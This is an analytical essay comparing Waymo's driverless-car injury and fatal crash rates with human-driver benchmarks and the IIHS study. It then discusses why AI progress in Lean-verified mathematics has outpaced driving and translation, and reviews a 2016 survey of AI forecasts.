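Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they carry passengers. Per mile, they have roughly 70 to 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. They probably have fewer fatal crashes too, but they haven't driven enough miles to establish that. No other company publishes enough data for outsiders to work out its crash rate.

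### Waymo's record

Crashes per mile are a better measure than total crashes, as long as the definition of a crash stays the same. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also had many more cars on the road. The L.A. Times puts Waymo's rate at about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of that drop probably comes from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report the most trivial damage.

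Crashes that injure someone make a fairer comparison. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human crash benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance in the same areas, is 3.77. Multiplying both rates by the distance gives the company's estimate of the crashes it avoided:

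Human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 = 1,023 crashes

Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 = 182 crashes

Difference: 841 crashes

A crash counts if it injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, no matter who caused it. In a blog post, Waymo (2026) restated the 841 crashes as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury. "At least" is too strong for a number that depends on an estimated benchmark, even though every injury crash hurts at least one person.

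Waymo's advantage varies a lot between types of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which a car can do little to prevent if it is the one in front.

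Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these, and Waymo had three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance. Waymo counts a crash only if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death, and classes the severity as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report. If it had missed three such crashes, the reduction would be 90%.

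### Where the human benchmark comes from

To calculate the injury crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate. They leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They then divide the number of vehicles in injury crashes by the miles people drove on the same types of road.

Waymo's crash rate is per vehicle, so a fair human benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

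The researchers next adjust for location. People crash more often in dense city centres, where Waymo does much of its driving, than in suburbs, so the researchers weight each district by the miles Waymo drives there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but they don't adjust for the time of day because the figures for human mileage are yearly averages.

Finally, they correct for crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes. The records therefore contain only 68% of them, and the researchers divide by 0.68:

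Benchmark = police-reported rate / 0.68

Removing the 32% correction from the human rate of 3.77 gives a reported rate of about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68). Waymo's estimated reduction would then be about 74% (1 − 0.67/2.56) instead of 82%, and the estimated number of crashes avoided would be about 514 instead of 841. Some correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report every crash in which someone claims to be hurt. But the 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ from city to city.

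Airbag data are a useful check because airbags go off whether or not anyone complains of an injury. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle occurred 0.29 times per million miles for Waymo's cars, compared with 1.61 for human drivers. That is also an 82% reduction, and Waymo did not correct for unreported crashes.

About 498 of the 841 avoided crashes are in the Bay Area, which accounts for less than a third of the miles. This is because San Francisco's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles. If the location adjustment makes San Francisco's benchmark too high, the total number of avoided crashes is too high as well.

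### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published a separate comparison in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, the researchers removed the Waymo crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, instead of adding an estimate of the crashes that people don't report.

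The researchers began with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. They read the description of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

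Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for people driving in the same urban areas. Their rate of crashes with an injury was 81% lower.

These judgements were subjective, but mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and the researchers counted 64 as serious enough to report. Matching the human rate would have taken about 203, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 they left out. They were also strict with Waymo, counting 39 crashes that they rated only a "maybe".

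IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin, by 4%. Waymo had driven just 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

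The result for San Francisco is more puzzling. Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction in all crashes, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes and use different human benchmarks. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo was driving mainly in the city. The IIHS injury rate for human drivers is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is about 4.56 before the correction for unreported crashes.

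Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is probably fairer than the IIHS figure, because it compares the company's cars with people driving in the same districts. Replacing it with the IIHS figure, corrected in the same way for unreported crashes, lowers the number of avoided crashes across all five areas from 841 to about 440, and the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. Waymo's advantage is large either way, but the number of crashes it has avoided is much less certain than the company's wording suggests.

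The IIHS injury figure, an 81% reduction, may be too high. Waymo had 14 crashes with a known injury and another seven of unknown severity. If all seven hurt someone, the reduction is about 72%. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymos had no occupants who could be injured. If those cars had carried people and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, the reduction would be about 61%, again counting every crash of unknown severity as an injury.

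Empty seats benefit the public because nobody gets hurt in them, but they don't show that the car drives well. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

### Who hit whom?

Most of Waymo's serious crashes seem to be other people's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 others, something else hit a stopped Waymo, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and the blame for the other four was mixed or unclear.

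Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and might have been at fault. The car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Waymo says a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Understanding AI asks whether the car should already have been going more slowly, since parents were dropping off their children.

The descriptions come from Waymo, so they may favour the company. A car can also contribute to a crash in which another driver hits it from behind, for instance by braking needlessly. In one case, a Waymo stopped because it detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers, whereas one would expect them to be rear-ended more often if they constantly braked without warning. With only 13 such crashes, though, the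 difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's typical mistake is stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent one of its cars onto a San Francisco freeway that it wasn't supposed to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's safety comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it excludes some of the crashes that a driverless car stopped in the wrong place is most likely to cause.

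### Has Waymo driven far enough to show that it prevents deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that a car has to drive an enormous distance before their absence means much. Suppose human drivers have F fatal crashes per mile. If a driverless car were just as dangerous, its chance of driving n miles without one would be (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that it is safer, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

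n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026.

But Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a collision in San Francisco involving several vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rear-ended a Waymo that was slowing to turn, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The L.A. Times says Waymo didn't appear to be at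 fault in any of the three.

There may have been other fatal crashes. Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a crash involving two Waymos on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries. Waymo has therefore had at least three fatal crashes. Only two of them fall within the 271.3 million miles, because the company's figures don't cover Dallas or anything after June.

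Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a better comparison than the national death rate, which is the wrong benchmark for city streets and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. In the four urban areas they studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

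If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, we would expect about six such crashes, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the 5% threshold that researchers usually require. The comparison also slightly favors Waymo, because the human figures include roads with higher speed limits, where crashes are more likely to kill. The expected number on Waymo's streets may therefore be lower than six.

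Counting only crashes that the driver caused doesn't settle the matter either. Waymo's cars appear to have caused no fatal crashes, but people don't cause all of theirs. If people caused half, they would be expected to cause three over the same distance, with about a 5% chance of causing none. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test of deaths.

The evidence on fatal crashes could become clearer fairly soon. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and even at that rate it should double its total mileage before the end of 2027. If its fatal crashes doubled too, it would have four, compared with about twelve for human drivers over the same distance. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of four or fewer would be under 1%.

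Measuring the death rate precisely would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's current pace. Estimates this large typically rely on a normal distribution, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when there are few crashes. This is a good reason to use exact probabilities for small numbers, as in the calculation with two deaths, but even exact probabilities can't give a precise estimate from so little data.

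To study deaths without waiting for them to happen on the road, Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. One would expect the first result from any car driven soberly and within the speed limit. Because the company tested its own software in its own simulator, the study is weaker evidence than the same result on the road would be.

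### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's cars are newer than most, so part of the difference could come from better brakes and crash protection. The insurer Swiss Re tested this with Waymo, using claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the car explained very little. Human-driven cars have improved since then, and automatic emergency braking is now common. It prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so adding it to every car in the benchmark would reduce human crashes by only about an eighth, even if none had it already.

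A more serious objection is that drunk, tired and distracted drivers raise the average human crash rate. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. Both points are fair, but they don't show whether its cars are safer than a sober driver.

Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Alcohol is much less common in minor injury crashes, but removing 53.5% of all injury crashes from the benchmark, and assuming that the impaired drivers covered no miles, gives a rough upper limit on how much those drivers raise the human crash rate.

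| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without impaired, distracted and tired drivers | 1.75 | 62% |
| Without either | 1.19 | 44% |

The comparison in the last row is deliberately biased against Waymo, and Waymo still does much better. Its cars therefore probably injure fewer people than an ordinary sober driver would. It is unclear whether they also do better than the most careful drivers, because nobody has measured how often such drivers crash in these cities.

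All of these figures are for city streets. Neither study includes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' crashes in the IIHS areas happened. The five areas also get little snow. Within them, Waymo seems to use slower roads than human drivers do. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's adjustment for location should correct for some of this, but it may miss differences between neighbouring streets. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the L.A. Times that they are probably much safer in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

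Waymo chose which outcomes to report and how to calculate the benchmark. Hawkins (2026) reported in March that some safety advocates considered its data incomplete, and sceptics quoted by the L.A. Times point out that companies have a reason to leave out or misclassify incidents. But Waymo can point to peer-reviewed papers on its method and to data files that let anyone repeat the calculation, and the law requires it to report its injury crashes. It reports its mileage voluntarily, but it would have to be overstating that figure more than fivefold to cancel out its advantage.

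The IIHS study is the best answer to this objection, though it isn't completely independent. It uses Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, and two of its three researchers had worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind. Still, its researchers used a different method, worked for insurers rather than Waymo, and found a similar reduction in injuries.

The record also combines many versions of the software, so a good average since 2020 doesn't guarantee the next update will be as safe. Waymo says splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare. As the fleet grows, Waymo should be able to publish results for each year, which would show whether the cars are still improving.

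Waymo can also reduce crashes per mile while adding to the total miles driven. Streetsblog (2026) objects that the company hasn't shown that its taxis replace private car trips, and that total driving in San Francisco has gone up. Waymo replies that it would have to increase all driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall. This isn't the right test, because if its taxis replaced no human driving, every crash they caused would be an extra one, however little traffic grew.

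At Waymo's published rates, its cars reduce injury crashes if people would otherwise have driven more than about 18% (0.67/3.77) of its miles. Roughly half of its miles in California have a passenger on board, so a little over a third of those would need to replace car trips. The actual share is probably higher, since many passengers would otherwise have called a taxi, but the figure of 841 crashes assumes that people would otherwise have driven all of Waymo's miles.

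### Harm without a crash

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless vehicle safety, thinks a lower crash rate isn't enough to call a car safe. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen argued that a driverless vehicle also has to stay within its operating limits and meet legal and ethical requirements. By that standard, a car that passes a stopped school bus has failed even if no child is crossing. A low average crash rate can't excuse a company that knows about such a fault and doesn't fix it.

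Crash statistics also leave out harm caused by delays. If a stationary driverless car blocks a fire engine for three minutes and someone dies in the fire, the death won't appear in Waymo's data or in the benchmark. Human drivers block fire engines too, but nobody counts how often, so there is no way to tell which is worse. Cities could start by recording these incidents for both driverless cars and human drivers.

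A car can also make an injury worse after the crash. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles per hour, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it off. His foot wasn't broken. This counts as one injury crash in the statistics, just as it would if the car had moved away at once. Moving can be the wrong decision too. In 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless one from Cruise, then Waymo's main American competitor. The Cruise car stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

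Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. The industry continued, but a company's worst incident can matter more to its future than its average safety record. Koopman's objection doesn't refute the injury figures, but it means that Waymo could crash much less often than human drivers and still have unacceptable faults, some of which a competent human driver wouldn't have.

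### Other companies

None of this evidence can be extended to other operators. IIHS explains that American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate.

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to the following March, according to Understanding AI, but it blacks out the crash descriptions in its reports. Its cars had driven a million miles without a supervisor by September 2026. The human rate in the IIHS study was about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate Tesla's cars would have a 22% chance of driving that far without one. Even a perfect record would therefore be weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers.

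Zoox had five crashes with injuries between August 2025 and March 2026, and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small American cities, had two. Some of these vehicles had safety drivers, who don't always make a vehicle safer. One May Mobility safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, which prevented the car from steering itself, and it hit a fire hydrant.

Driverless cars may not all be equally safe. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were, or might have been, serious enough for a person to call the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise may have had worse crashes, or only fewer trivial ones, and nobody can tell which without knowing its mileage.

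The largest gap in the evidence is in China. Baidu's Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, which would be enough for a good comparison of injury crashes. But the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data for these vehicles, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, says its censors remove posts about crashes involving them. Outsiders mostly learn about failures too big to hide. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

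## Why has mathematics advanced faster than everyday tasks?

Mathematics has probably advanced faster mainly because a computer can check a proof, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. A system that proves theorems can fail nine times out of ten and still be useful, while a self-driving car has to get almost every mile right the first time. An older explanation, which fits driving better than language, is Moravec's paradox: reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard, because evolution has given people far more practice at perception.

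### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won. The company Harmonic also reached the gold-medal standard, with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, according to the timeline on Lean's website.

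AI has solved nearly all of Tier 4, the hardest tier of the research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, much sooner than Epoch expected. Professors and postdocs wrote most of the questions, each condensing a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a program can check. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that some of the problems might remain unsolved for decades, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 private questions left after Epoch removed faulty ones. Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

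The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number x, and the hypothesis implies that its error never gets much larger than √x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 130 too many, which is well below √x, or 1,000. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

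Alpöge contributed much of the plan. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude's answer was √X. Alpöge writes in his announcement, which thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the two to a skilful jockey on a fast horse, in a news report reprinted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been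 solved?*

The proof is therefore better evidence of what a leading mathematician and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone. Announcements also leave out the failures. To avoid both problems, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems worked without human guidance, on a budget of $300 per problem, and had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. No person had solved these problems either, so the result doesn't show that machines are worse than mathematicians, but it does show that the famous successes may have depended heavily on guidance, bigger budgets and the choice of problem.

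### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He explained this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large, efficient parts of the brain for it. Abstract thought, he guessed, is less than 100,000 years old. People see and move without noticing any effort, so they underestimate how much computing is involved. They find logic hard because they have to use parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes.

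The early history of AI fits this paradox well. In 1956, a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics, when no robot could cross a cluttered room. The paradox also helps explain why teenagers need so little practice to learn to drive, since evolution has prepared their brains for seeing and moving.

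Later events fit less well. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. GPT-3, that year's leading language model, got most two-digit multiplications wrong, and machines didn't reach the olympiad's gold-medal standard for almost another five years. So driving came first, at least in easy conditions. The tasks that were easy for machines in Moravec's day were short and formal. Research problems, which can take a person years, turned out to be hard for machines too.

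Fluent conversation fits Moravec's paradox less well. Almost every child learns to talk without lessons, but hardly anyone learns to prove theorems that way, so the paradox suggests that conversation should be harder for a machine. Yet ChatGPT could hold a fluent conversation in 2022 and was still bad at mathematics. Language is much younger than eyesight, and machines do worse in spoken conversation, where timing and tone of voice matter, so someone could still defend Moravec on this example. But neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, and recognising objects is an ancient skill.

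Moravec's explanation is probably right about why people misjudge the difficulty of perception. It is less useful for predicting what machines will learn next, because a network can learn a skill from enough recorded examples, however long the skill took to evolve.

### Fifty tries and a perfect checker

Suppose a system solves a certain problem once in ten tries, and a checker can tell without fail whether an answer is right. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

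1 − (1 − 0.1)<sup>n</sup>

If a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 50 tries is right is 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 99.5%. With a checker to find the right answer, the system becomes very reliable even though its success rate on each try hasn't improved. Without the checker, the user would have 50 answers, about five of them right, and no way to tell which.

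Lean is close to a perfect checker. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, adds them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrites this as 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, a small program, checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any doesn't. Nobody has to understand the argument. A machine-written prose draft of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but several independent programs accepted the Lean version within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. (Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.) People still had to make sure that the theorem proved was the real Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in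 Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Checking each step helps even more than checking the finished proof. If a system gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time, it will get all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the checker tests every step as soon as the system writes it, the system needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. Real proofs are harder than this, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof.

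Developers also use the checker in reinforcement learning, so they can train a model on millions of its own attempts without paying anyone to mark the answers.

A company can have AI generate huge amounts of text in search of a proof, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion word fragments, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026). That is roughly as much text as a million books. Nearly all of it could be useless as long as the final proof passed the check in Lean. OpenAI published the Lean proof so that others could verify it. Its researchers helped by carrying key ideas from one group of agents to another.

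### Where retrying stops working

The figure of 99.5% assumes that the tries are independent, with a one-in-ten chance each time. In practice, a model tends to fail the same problems repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports the results of 32 runs of GPT-5 on the easier tiers of the benchmark. The model solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% in at least one of the 32. If it had had an independent 29% chance at every problem on every run, it would have solved practically all of them. It was then given 100 more tries at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it still solved none. Retrying can make up for unreliability, but it helps much less when the model lacks the necessary idea.

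The checker can also be wrong. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If the same system gets ten of 100 tries right, the checker will accept those ten and, on average, nine of the 90 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 53% chance of being right. More tries won't improve this, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

Researchers check translations with learned metrics, which are unreliable. Generating more versions of a document creates more chances that a bad one will score highly and be chosen. For example, metrics have scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh when the translation was supposed to be in Kazakh. Nobody can write down in advance everything that a good translation of a novel has to preserve, whereas a proof is right if it establishes the stated theorem.

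Checking is weak in mathematics too when a program compares only final answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update by Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone noted that models had solved two of his problems using numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. He later said that GPT-6 Astra's solution to the last unsolved problem, also one of his, was close to his own solution.

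A theorem prover with a 10% success rate may be valuable because it can retry failed proofs, but a driver can't retry after a collision. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they get through 99.9996% of miles without one. A car that managed only 99.9% would hurt someone about every thousand miles.

Driving software compares many possible manoeuvres before choosing one, which is a sort of retrying, but it scores them using its own predictions. If it fails to recognise a construction zone, it may give a high score to a path into the closed lane, and comparing more paths won't reveal the mistake. Engineers can let the software crash in a simulator as often as they like, which is probably the closest thing driving has to the proof checker Lean. But the results are less reliable where the simulator models the road inaccurately.

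### The tasks compared

| Task | Can a program check the result? | Cost of a failed attempt | Training data | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, for a formal proof or a known answer | Computing time | Papers and textbooks, plus any number of checked attempts | None |
| Translation | Only roughly | Small for a draft, large if nobody notices a serious mistake | Plentiful for major languages, scarce for most others | None for text |
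| Language understanding | Yes for questions with set answers, no for open conversation | Usually small, but larger in medicine or law | Plentiful in major languages | None for text; voice and timing in speech |
| Driving | Only after the event, or imperfectly in a simulator | Possibly a death | Many hours of ordinary driving, few examples of rare events | Constant, within fractions of a second |

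Mathematics has an advantage in every column and driving in none, so we can't tell from the table which feature matters most. The tasks in between are more informative, and they don't fit well with the argument that mathematics advanced faster because its answers are easier to check. Translation has no reliable checker, yet machines matched ordinary professionals on common kinds of text before they could do research mathematics. Fluent conversation also lacks a reliable checker and came before research mathematics, so it fits neither explanation well.

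This is probably because people had already written an enormous number of translations and conversations for networks to imitate. A model's next-word predictions can also be checked against the text itself, although this tests whether the model can continue the text, not whether its answer is true or useful. A machine therefore seems to have two ways to become good at a task. It can imitate plentiful human examples, which tends to bring it to about the level of the people who produced them. It can also practise against a checker, which can take it further because nobody has to know the answer beforehand. Translation has mostly had to rely on imitation. Driving can use both methods, but there are few examples of the events that matter most, and the checker is a simulator.

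A good checker isn't enough either, since GPT-6 Astra still failed to solve 66 Erdős problems. Programs can also test much software automatically, yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability and scored 164 on the matching software index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Companies' choices about what to train their models on probably explain some of the differences between tasks.

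### What mathematics says about the other tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to the Riemann proof by predicting that the same methods would "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI's ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible because there is no definite test for a wedding plan.

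Mathematical ability may carry over very little to other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but failed about two-thirds of the Last Translation Benchmark, including the sentence about the two nurses. That benchmark is deliberately hard for machines, but the inference about the nurses is trivial compared with a research problem in number theory. The model could surely have made it if asked, but nothing in the task indicated that the question mattered.

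Success in mathematics weakens one argument against the thirty-year forecast, the claim that machines can't do work requiring long chains of original reasoning. But translators and drivers seldom need such reasoning. A driver mostly needs to avoid rare mistakes and a translator needs to notice what matters in a sentence, and a machine's ability to prove theorems is little evidence that it can do either. Yudkowsky counts improving AI itself among the things one can test. If he is right, better methods found through such testing could also help indirectly with translation and driving. More direct evidence for the forecast would be a better checker for those tasks, such as a simulator that predicted which construction zones would confuse a real car, or a program that caught serious translation errors as dependably as a careful bilingual reader.

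## How accurate have past forecasts been, and what do forecasters expect now?

Forecasters have been roughly right about translation, far too cautious about mathematics and mostly too optimistic about driving. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to translate as well as a bilingual amateur by 2024, which is about when it happened. They expected machines to match the best students in a university mathematics contest by 2050, but it took only nine years. Car executives repeatedly promised driverless cars by dates that have all passed.

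### The 2016 survey

In 2016, Grace and colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Their median forecasts were 2024 for translation, 2026 for school essays and 2027 for truck driving.

For translation, the researchers were forecasting when machines would reach amateur quality. The survey question, printed in the paper's appendix, compares the machine with a person who is "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". The machine has to do about as well as this person "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. A caption in the paper can suggest otherwise, because it describes every milestone as "expert/professional performance".

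The essay had to earn high grades in a high-school history class and get past plagiarism detectors. The date for truck driving is when machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted them.

The researchers expected progress in mathematics to take much longer. They expected machines to take 34 years, until about 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. They expected it to take 43 years, until about 2060, for machines to routinely come up with theorems worthy of a top journal and prove them.

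Some researchers named the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance for each of three fixed dates. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve F<sub>i</sub>(t) to each person's three answers, giving the probability that person i assigned to arrival by year t, and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/N) × Σ F<sub>i</sub>(t)

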